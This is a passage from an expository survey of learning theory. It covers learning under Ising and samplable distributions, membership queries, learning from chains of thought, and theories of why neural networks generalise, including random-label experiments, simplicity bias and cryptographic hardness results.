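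In *Low-Degree Learning from Localization Schemes*, Chandrasekaran and colleagues extended the method to many *Ising models*. These are distributions in which each pair of bits has a number specifying how strongly the two tend to agree or disagree, as with voters whose friends influence them. The learner fits all the coefficients of its polynomial at once by regression.

The main condition is that the dependence between bits is weak enough. Whichever bits we fix, if we keep resampling the others one at a time, their values must quickly become almost independent of their starting values. In the version with the simplest conditions, the total strength of each bit's interactions must also stay below a fixed bound.

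The proof uses a form of noise instead of calculations with parities. The noise erases each bit with probability δ, then redraws the erased bits from their correct distribution given the bits that remain. If this rarely changes a rule's output, a polynomial of degree about log(1/ε)/δ approximates the rule well. The known bounds on the noise sensitivity of halfspaces, constant-depth circuits and other classes under uniform inputs carry over to these models.

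The running times match those for uniform inputs, apart from logarithmic factors in the exponent and constants that depend on the strength of the interactions. For example, halfspaces take n^Õ(1/ε²) time to learn, even in the agnostic setting. The theorem does not cover strongly dependent inputs, such as the votes of an electorate that is nearly always unanimous.

### Inputs that an efficient process can produce

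A weaker assumption is that some efficient process produces the inputs. *Samplability makes learning easier* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) defines a distribution as having size s if a circuit with s gates turns uniformly random bits into inputs with exactly that distribution. The distribution is *samplable* if s is polynomial in n. Standard PAC learning also requires success on distributions from which drawing even one input takes longer than polynomial time.

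They proved that this requirement can make an enormous difference. There is a class on n bits whose VC dimension is at least 2^(n/2), so learning it under every distribution takes exponentially many examples. Yet unless ε is exponentially small, a simple algorithm learns it to error O(ε) under every distribution of size s ≥ n, using only

O(s log s / ε²)

examples and about n times as many steps. The theorem needs no unproved assumption.

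The class is built from a random set H of about 2^(n/2) inputs and contains every rule that outputs 0 outside H. It shatters H, and a distribution spread evenly over H makes it hard to learn. But H has no pattern, so storing some of its members and outputting those is close to the best way for a small circuit to generate inputs in H. For any fixed distribution, once its k most likely inputs are ignored, the chance that a random H contains more than ε of the remaining probability is at most e^(−εk/6). There are only about s^O(s) circuits of size s, so when k is a large enough multiple of (s log s)/ε, some H contains at most ε of the remaining probability for every distribution these circuits generate. Blanc and colleagues call such a set *evasive*.

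The learner memorises the labels in its sample and answers 0 everywhere else. It can be wrong only on members of H that it has not seen. A member with probability p is missing from m examples with probability (1 − p)ᵐ, so it adds at most p(1 − p)ᵐ ≤ 1/(em) to the expected error, where e ≈ 2.718. The k most likely members together add at most k/(em), and the others add at most ε.

A small increase in the distribution's complexity can make a class much harder to learn. For each s, Blanc and colleagues constructed a class that can be learned from polynomially many examples under distributions of size s but needs exponentially many under distributions of size about s × n log s.

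These classes contain rules that only enormous circuits can compute. For a class of polynomial-size circuits, polynomially many examples are always enough, so samplability can reduce only the computing time. To prove that it can reduce computing time, the paper assumes that one-way functions exist and that there are *explicit* evasive sets, which are large sets whose members a small circuit can recognise but which every samplable distribution mostly misses. The hard class consists of pseudo-random functions restricted to such a set. The existence of explicit evasive sets would imply P ≠ NP, so a proof is probably far off, but the paper proves that they exist if all circuits have access to a shared random function.

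All of these classes were constructed specially, and the standard hard classes remain hard to learn even when the examples must come from a distribution that a fast program can sample. In Kearns and Valiant's argument, the eavesdropper quickly generates her own training examples, so their distribution is samplable. Monotone functions also remain hard, because they can label the inputs with exactly half their bits set to 1 in any way, and a short program can sample those inputs by shuffling the bits.

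### Asking for labels

Membership queries make juntas easy. Suppose the target is x₂ ∧ x₇ on eight bits, and the learner has seen 11111111 with label 1 and 00000000 with label 0. It can find a relevant bit by binary search:

| Query | Label | Remaining pair with different labels | Positions where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00001111 | 0 | 00001111 and 11111111 | 1 to 4 |
| 00111111 | 0 | 00111111 and 11111111 | 1 and 2 |
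| 01111111 | 1 | 00111111 and 01111111 | 2 |

Each query is halfway between the two inputs, and its label must differ from the label of one of them. When the inputs differ in only one position, flipping that bit changes the output, so the bit is relevant.

To find the other relevant bits, the learner stores one labelled input for each setting of the relevant bits it already knows, and predicts that input's label for every input with the same setting. Whenever a random example contradicts a prediction, another binary search reveals a new relevant bit. For a 3-junta on 1,000 bits, the searches take at most 30 queries in all, whereas exhaustive search must check 166 million sets of variables. The total time is polynomial in n and 2ᵏ for every distribution.

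Queries also help with *monotone* DNFs, in which no variable is negated. From random examples alone, these are essentially as hard to learn as general DNFs, because we can give each negated variable a new name and treat it as a separate variable. With queries, the learner can build the formula one term at a time. It takes a positive example that its current formula rejects, changes each 1 to 0 in turn, and undoes any change that makes the label 0. The variables still set to 1 are exactly those of a term in the target. If the target is (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (x₃ ∧ x₄) and the example is 1110, the learner keeps only the third change, which leaves 1100 and the term x₁ ∧ x₂.

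Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm uses queries to learn finite automata in polynomial time under every distribution. This class is hard to learn from random examples alone if RSA is secure.

For general DNFs, the strongest result combines queries with uniform inputs. It starts with a search by Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour that finds every parity with a large coefficient without trying all 2ⁿ. The search goes through the variables in order and decides whether each belongs to the parity. It keeps a partial choice only if its weight, the sum of the squared coefficients of the parities that match it, is large enough. The squares of all the coefficients add up to 1, so at most 100 partial choices can have weight 0.01 or more at any stage. To estimate the weight after r variables, the learner compares the labels of pairs of inputs that agree on the other n − r bits. Random examples almost never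 include such pairs, so the learner uses queries to get them.

This search also solves the noisy parity problem, on which Gaussian elimination fails. If the answers agree with a hidden parity on 90% of inputs, that parity has coefficient 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, no matter which answers are wrong.

In 1997 Jeffrey Jackson used the search for correlated parities to learn DNFs with s terms in time polynomial in n, s and 1/ε. Suppose the target has ten terms and the two labels are equally common. Then some term is true on at least 5% of inputs, and those inputs all have label 1. An AND of literals is an average of parities of those literals, up to sign, so at least one parity has a correlation with the target of at least 0.05 in absolute value. That parity or its negation is right at least 52.5% of the time. The argument also works when inputs have unequal weights, and Jackson adapted the search to find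 a suitable parity after boosting changes the weights. The final hypothesis is a weighted vote of parities.

The table compares the best known times, most of them from Servedio, for fixed ε.

| Class | Random examples, any distribution | Random examples, uniform inputs | Queries, uniform inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-juntas | about nᵏ | about n^(0.6k), or n^(0.56k) with the faster matrix multiplication of October 2026 | polynomial in n and 2ᵏ |
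| Decision trees with s leaves | n^O(log s) | n^O(log s) | polynomial in n and s |
| DNFs with polynomially many terms | 2^Õ(n^(1/3)) | n^O(log n) | polynomial |
| Circuits of a fixed depth | slightly below 2ⁿ for depth 3 | quasi-polynomial | quasi-polynomial |

Queries do not help with pseudo-random functions, and they may not help with DNFs under arbitrary distributions either. Angluin and Michael Kharitonov proved, under an assumption about one-way functions, that polynomial-size DNFs are either efficiently learnable without queries or not efficiently learnable even with them. Their proof uses digital signatures. If every genuine input carries a signature that the learner cannot forge, and the target gives the same answer to everything unsigned, then the learner gains nothing by querying a new input. The form of the hypothesis still matters too. Vitaly Feldman showed that learning DNFs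 properly remains hard with queries unless RP = NP.

### Seeing the steps of the computation

A label is the result of a computation, and some training data also include the intermediate steps. For example, the label might be the output of a circuit of 100 two-input gates on 20 input bits. A learner that sees only the final labels and tries every circuit has up to 226,576¹⁰⁰ candidates. If each example also lists the output of every gate, in the order in which the circuit computes them, the learner can treat each gate as a separate learning problem whose inputs are the original bits and the earlier gates' outputs. Each gate has at most 226,576 possibilities, so the learner tries fewer than 23 million in total. If each learned gate is wrong on at most a fraction ε/100 of inputs, the final answer is wrong on at most a fraction ε.

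Polynomial-size circuits, including those that compute pseudo-random functions, thus become efficiently learnable. The idea goes back to 1988 work by Ronald Rivest and Robert Sloan.

In this scheme every gate is a new function to learn, so longer computations require more examples. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) considers computations that repeat a single rule, as language models do when they write out their reasoning. A *next-token generator* maps a string to one new symbol, which is appended to the string. After T repetitions, the last symbol is the answer, and the T new symbols form the *chain of thought*.

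Suppose the generator outputs 0 if the last two bits are both 1, and 1 otherwise. Starting from 11, it appends 0, then 1, then 1. For T = 3, an ordinary training example contains only the input 11 and the final answer 1. An example with its chain gives three labelled pairs for the same rule: 11 with 0, 110 with 1, and 1101 with 1. In general, m chains of length T become mT ordinary examples. A fast algorithm that can find a generator consistent with such pairs can also learn from chains.

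When the generator is a halfspace of the last d bits, a learner that sees the chains can learn the class in polynomial time by linear programming. Without the chains, O(d²/ε) examples are still enough for fixed δ, whatever T is, but no efficient algorithm can learn the class if constant-depth threshold circuits are hard to learn. The proof shows that one halfspace, applied repeatedly to a suitably expanded input, can simulate any such circuit.

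Joshi and colleagues also constructed a generator class that can imitate every Turing machine with S states for T steps. The number of examples needed to learn this class depends mainly on the program length S and at most slightly on the running time T. When the examples show the intermediate steps, learning takes time polynomial in T.

For a general class of yes/no generators with VC dimension d, an earlier bound on the number of examples grew like d log T when the learner saw the chains of thought and like dT when it saw only final answers, where T is the number of generation steps. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, showed that with chains the number need not depend on T. With only final answers, almost any rate of growth between constant and proportional to T occurs for some class. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive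 Chain-of-Thought* (2026) then reduced the number with chains to the ordinary PAC optimum, a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/ε, but its learner is far too slow to use.

Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, reached the same optimum with bagging, in which several generators vote on each symbol. For T = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, 16 generators are enough. The number of examples a single consistent generator needs can grow with log T, because it must be right at every step. When generators vote, each can be wrong at some steps, as long as most are right at each one.

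### Steps from several sources

All these results assume that one generator produced every chain. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen et al., 2026) studies data from several sources that always agree on the final answer but reach it by different steps, and proves that two sources can be enough to make the steps useless.

The construction takes a hard rule that can be written both as an AND of halfspaces and as an OR of other halfspaces. One source computes the AND, the other computes the OR, and both show the value of each halfspace. Every halfspace in the AND has value 1 when the label is 1, and every halfspace in the OR has value 0 when the label is 0. If the first source supplies exactly the examples labelled 1 and the second supplies the rest, the values shown for each example are all ones or all zeros, and the learner could have written them itself from the label.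 Knowing which source supplied each example doesn't help either, since that also only repeats the label.

No efficient algorithm can then reach any fixed error below ½ if either certain lattice problems take nearly exponential time even on quantum computers, or local pseudo-random generators with polynomially longer outputs exist. The learner can still fit one chain generator to each source and produce two candidate chains for a new input, one of which is almost always correct. In this construction, though, the candidates are just "all ones, so 1" and "all zeros, so 0".

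Learning can also be hard when the source of each chain is random and unrecorded. In the lattice version of the proof, exactly one intermediate value is 1 whenever the answer is 1, and each source lists the values in a different rotation, so the position of the 1 in the mixture is completely random. A modest number of chains from any single source would make the class easy to learn, but no efficient algorithm can pick them out. The proof requires the number of sources to grow slowly with the size of the problem, but Joshi and colleagues conjecture that two are enough here as well.

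The learner avoids this difficulty if it can choose which examples come with steps. It starts with a sample of examples labelled with final answers and requests chains of steps for a small batch, all from one source. A generator that fits the batch will probably be right on at least three quarters of the sample. The learner then gives more weight to the examples that this generator gets wrong and requests a new batch, possibly from a different source. Boosting combines the generators into an accurate rule. The number of rounds grows only slightly faster than log(1/ε), and the number of chains needed from each source does not depend on ε.

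## What class complexity explains about neural networks

A neural network is a circuit whose gates, called *units*, each compute a weighted sum of their inputs and apply a fixed *activation function* to it. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The designer fixes the layout, and training adjusts the weights, usually by *stochastic gradient descent*. This method measures the network's error on a small batch of examples, changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. Each setting of the weights gives one rule, so the layout defines a hypothesis class.

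The class of functions that a large neural network can represent is so rich that bounds based on the class's size or VC dimension give no useful guarantee. Yet trained networks often predict well on new data.

### Training on random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how much such networks can fit. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs of ten kinds of object. They replaced every training label with a random one of the ten classes and trained the networks with the same settings as before. The table shows their runs without *regularisers*, such as a penalty on large weights.

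| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

All four networks reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels. Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer. The networks could also fit images of pure noise. A larger Inception network, trained on another image collection, ImageNet, fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

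Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2m + d weights can fit any labels on m different inputs of d numbers each. The first d weights turn each input into a single number, and we sort the inputs by that number. Hidden unit j has a threshold just below the jth number, so it outputs 0 on all earlier inputs and a positive value on the jth. We can then set the output weights in order, because the jth weight doesn't affect the network's output on earlier inputs. For CIFAR-10 this takes 103,072 weights, less than a tenth as many as the smallest network in the table has.

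The experiment refutes the idea that these networks generalise because their class is small. A bound that depends only on the class and the number of examples is the same for true and random labels. With random labels, Inception made no mistakes on the training images but was wrong on 90% of new ones. Any valid bound of this kind must therefore allow a gap of 90 percentage points between training and test error, even for the true labels, where the gap was only 14.

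Considering only the part of the class that training can reach does not help. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* explains that the same training procedure found weights that fit the random labels, so this part is also too large. Regularisers do not account for the result either, since turning them on raised Inception's test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%.

The experiment is consistent with the theorems. The networks trained on random labels did no better than guessing on new images, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies. A class this rich cannot have a guarantee that covers every distribution, but a learner that uses it may still do well on photographs.

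Making the class larger can also reduce test error. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues found that as a model grows, its test error first falls, then rises until the model is just large enough to fit the training data perfectly, and then falls again. Beyond that size, many rules in the class fit the data, and a larger class may contain a smoother one. The test error therefore depends on which of these rules training produces.

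### A preference for simple functions

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues argue that networks strongly favour simple functions, even before training. They studied functions of seven bits, which have 128 possible inputs. Their network, with ten layers of 40 units, can compute all 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) of these functions. They set its weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. To measure a function's complexity K, they compressed its list of 128 outputs with a standard method.

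The probability of a function with complexity K fell roughly like 2⁻ᴷ. Many weight settings compute the same function, and simple functions have far more settings than complex ones. The number of functions with complexity K grows like 2ᴷ. There are about 2⁸⁰ times as many functions of complexity 100 as of complexity 20, but each is about 2⁸⁰ times less likely, so the network produces both levels of complexity about equally often. If the probability fell slightly more slowly, like 2^(−0.9K), functions of complexity 100 would together be 256 times as likely as those of complexity 20.

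Mingard and colleagues weakened the network's preference for simple functions by using an S-shaped activation function and drawing the initial weights from a wider range. With initial weights eight times as large, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but there were so many complex functions that together they were more likely than the simple ones. They then trained both versions of the network on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. The version with the stronger preference made far fewer mistakes on simple targets, but both did badly on very complex ones.

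Another of their experiments varied the size of the class. They trained on 100 inputs and discarded every function above some maximum complexity. For a learner that picks uniformly at random among the remaining functions that fit, the error grew in proportion to the maximum. The counting bound predicts this because the logarithm of the number of functions grows at the same rate. For the network with the strong preference, raising the maximum beyond the target's complexity made little difference, so class size mattered only when the learner lacked a strong enough preference among the functions in the class.

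The counting bound can be adapted to such a preference. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes the argument for *guess and check*, which draws random weights until the network fits every example. If random weights compute the target with probability p, this takes at most about 1/p tries on average. The learner is in effect choosing from a list of about 1/p rules drawn up without looking at the labels, so ln(1/p) replaces ln|H| in the bound. For p = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, roughly 720 examples are enough at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, however many functions the network can compute, although guessing could take 10³⁰ tries.

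Real training uses gradient descent, and Mingard and colleagues rely on evidence that it finds each function about as often as randomly chosen weights that fit the data would. Pakman and colleagues found a large difference between gradient descent and random choice when data are scarce. They studied networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, nearly all of them either +1 or −1, on small image collections. They estimated how many weight settings reach each accuracy level by using a random walk that avoids levels it has already visited often. On handwritten digits with 30 training images, a typical setting that fitted them all was right on 28.5% of test images, compared with 58.7% for gradient descent. With 600 training images, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. The preference built into the network's layout therefore explains much of the generalisation, but gradient descent adds a good deal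 more, at least for these small networks.

Seven-bit functions are also far from practical tasks. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one referee called the setting "extremely unrealistic". Mingard and colleagues replied that infinitely wide networks give very similar results, and that the small network can easily overfit, which is the behaviour they wanted to explain. They also report the same pattern on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, where networks with a weaker preference for simplicity made more mistakes. For these images, they had to use a different, rougher measure of complexity.

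A preference for simplicity helps only when the target is simple in the same sense. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, trained the activation function along with the rest of the network. For image classification, the best learned functions were almost identical to ReLU and a close relative. On several other tasks, activation functions that favour more complex rules did better. ReLU's preference for simplicity therefore suits image classification but not every task.

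### Giving some rules more weight

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that theory from before the deep-learning era already covers these results. Designers usually restrict a class to prevent overfitting, but they can instead keep a very large class and prefer some of its members to others. Wilson's example is a polynomial of degree 150, with a penalty on its coefficients that grows with the power of x. If the penalty doubles with each power, a coefficient of a given size is penalised 512 times as heavily on x¹⁰ as on x. When the data lie on a straight line, the fit with the smallest penalty is that line. When the data are pure noise, the polynomial can still fit them by using its higher powers, just as the networks fitted random labels.

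The corresponding theorem is a small change to the bound for agnostic learning. Before seeing any data, we give every rule h a weight P(h), so that the weights add up to at most 1. The proof again uses Hoeffding's inequality, but it allows each rule a failure probability of δ × P(h) instead of an equal share of δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule then satisfies

error(h) ≤ training error(h) + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)).

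The bound no longer depends on the number of rules, which may be infinite. If a rule h with an ℓ-bit description has weight P(h) = 2^−ℓ, then ln(1/P(h)) is about 0.693ℓ, so a network that fits the data has a good guarantee if its description is short.

This bound can be much lower for true labels than for random ones. Listing 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits. A network that fits them all determines the list, so its description almost certainly needs about as many bits, and the formula gives a useless error bound of 107%. For the true labels, Wilson cites a refined version of the bound, which guarantees with 95% confidence that a network with millions of weights has an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. The simple formula would give that figure for a network that makes no training mistakes and has a description of about 4,000 bits. Storing Inception's weights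 at 32 bits each takes 53 million bits, so guarantees of this kind depend on compressing the trained network drastically.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* objects that the theorem does not explain why a rule with a large weight would fit the data, which is the step that most needs explaining. The formula is valid for any weights fixed in advance, including weights that favour rules that no photographs follow. It gives a small number only if some rule with a large weight also fits the data, and that depends on the data. The classical theorems connect the size of a *class* to generalisation, whatever rules the class contains. The objectors know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single rule, and that simplicity depends on the language used to describe the rule.

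The objection seems right about explanation. Wilson's bound can certify a network after training without assuming that the target is simple, but it cannot predict that training will find a compressible network. Wilson answers that real data also tend to be compressible, as Goldblum and colleagues found, which is an empirical claim.

### Small networks that are hard to learn

A rule can have a short description and still be impossible to find in reasonable time. Every DNF is a network with one hidden layer, because one unit can compute each term and the output unit can compute their OR. The hardness results for DNFs therefore apply to small networks. They hold for all efficient methods, including those that train a much larger network.

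*Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) describes an earlier construction based on Oded Goldreich's candidate for a local pseudo-random generator. The construction fixes a secret string of n bits. Each input lists k positions in the string, and its label is a fixed function P of the secret bits at those positions. For example, if the secret is 0110 and P is exclusive-or, the input "positions 2 and 4" picks out the bits 1 and 0 and has label 1. Gaussian elimination would recover the secret when P is exclusive-or, so serious candidates use a more complicated P. If the generator is secure, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the labels of many random inputs from coin tosses.

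A small network can nevertheless compute the labels. We can write each input as k blocks of n bits, with a single 1 in each block to mark the position. The secret bit at that position is 1 exactly when the block has no 1 at any place where the secret has a 0. An AND of negated input bits can therefore check whether the k secret bits match a given pattern. There are at most 2ᵏ patterns, so 2ᵏ hidden units are enough, or 32 for k = 5. k must be larger for a learner that can use more examples, so the theorem requires the number of hidden units to grow with n, but the growth can be as slow as we like.

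As with other pseudo-random labels, the obstacle is computing time, not a lack of data. A large enough network could memorise all the training labels. But if the generator is secure for that many examples, the network will do no better on new inputs than the networks Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels.

*Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (2022) calls the existence of such generators a standard cryptographic assumption. Vardi's theorem of November 2026 gives a similar result from the assumption that learning with errors is hard. Under the stronger version of this assumption, no efficient algorithm learns all networks with one hidden layer if the number of units may grow somewhat faster than every fixed power of log N, where N is the number of input bits.

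If either assumption holds, the existence of a small network that recognises cats cannot explain why recognising cats is learnable. The target or the distribution of photographs must have some further structure that training can exploit. This structure must involve more than natural images lying on or near a *manifold*, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the number of pixels. That is a common suggestion, but *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* extends the construction to inputs that lie on a manifold.

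### Measuring the structure in data

Kolmogorov complexity cannot measure this further structure, since it is low for both conjunctions and pseudo-random labels. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure that accounts for computing time. Among all programs that run within a given time limit, we choose the one that minimises its own length plus the number of bits needed to encode the data using its predictions. The length of that program is the data's *epiplexity*, and the remaining bits count as random.

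Applied to the zoo's 4,096 labels, the definition separates the cases that matter for learning:

| Source of the labels | Structure, apart from a small fixed program | Remaining bits |
|---|---|---|
| A conjunction | about 20 bits | 0 |
| Coin tosses | almost none | about 4,096 |
| A pseudo-random function whose key is too long to find in the time allowed | almost none | about 4,096 |

The paper uses the measure to help explain why training on text carries over to other tasks more broadly than training on images does. Files of random keys and hashes are hard to predict but contain almost nothing to learn.

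Epiplexity is measured in bits, so like the size of a class, it measures how much structure there is but not what kind. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) reports that a training objective that extracts structure does not necessarily make that structure useful. Robert Batterman and James Woodward argued in 2025 that networks succeed on photographs because the pixels have particular statistical regularities, including correlations among many pixels at once and power-law patterns across scales. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) suggests that in many cases networks may learn mostly from a small set of statistics, but lists finding those statistics as an open problem.
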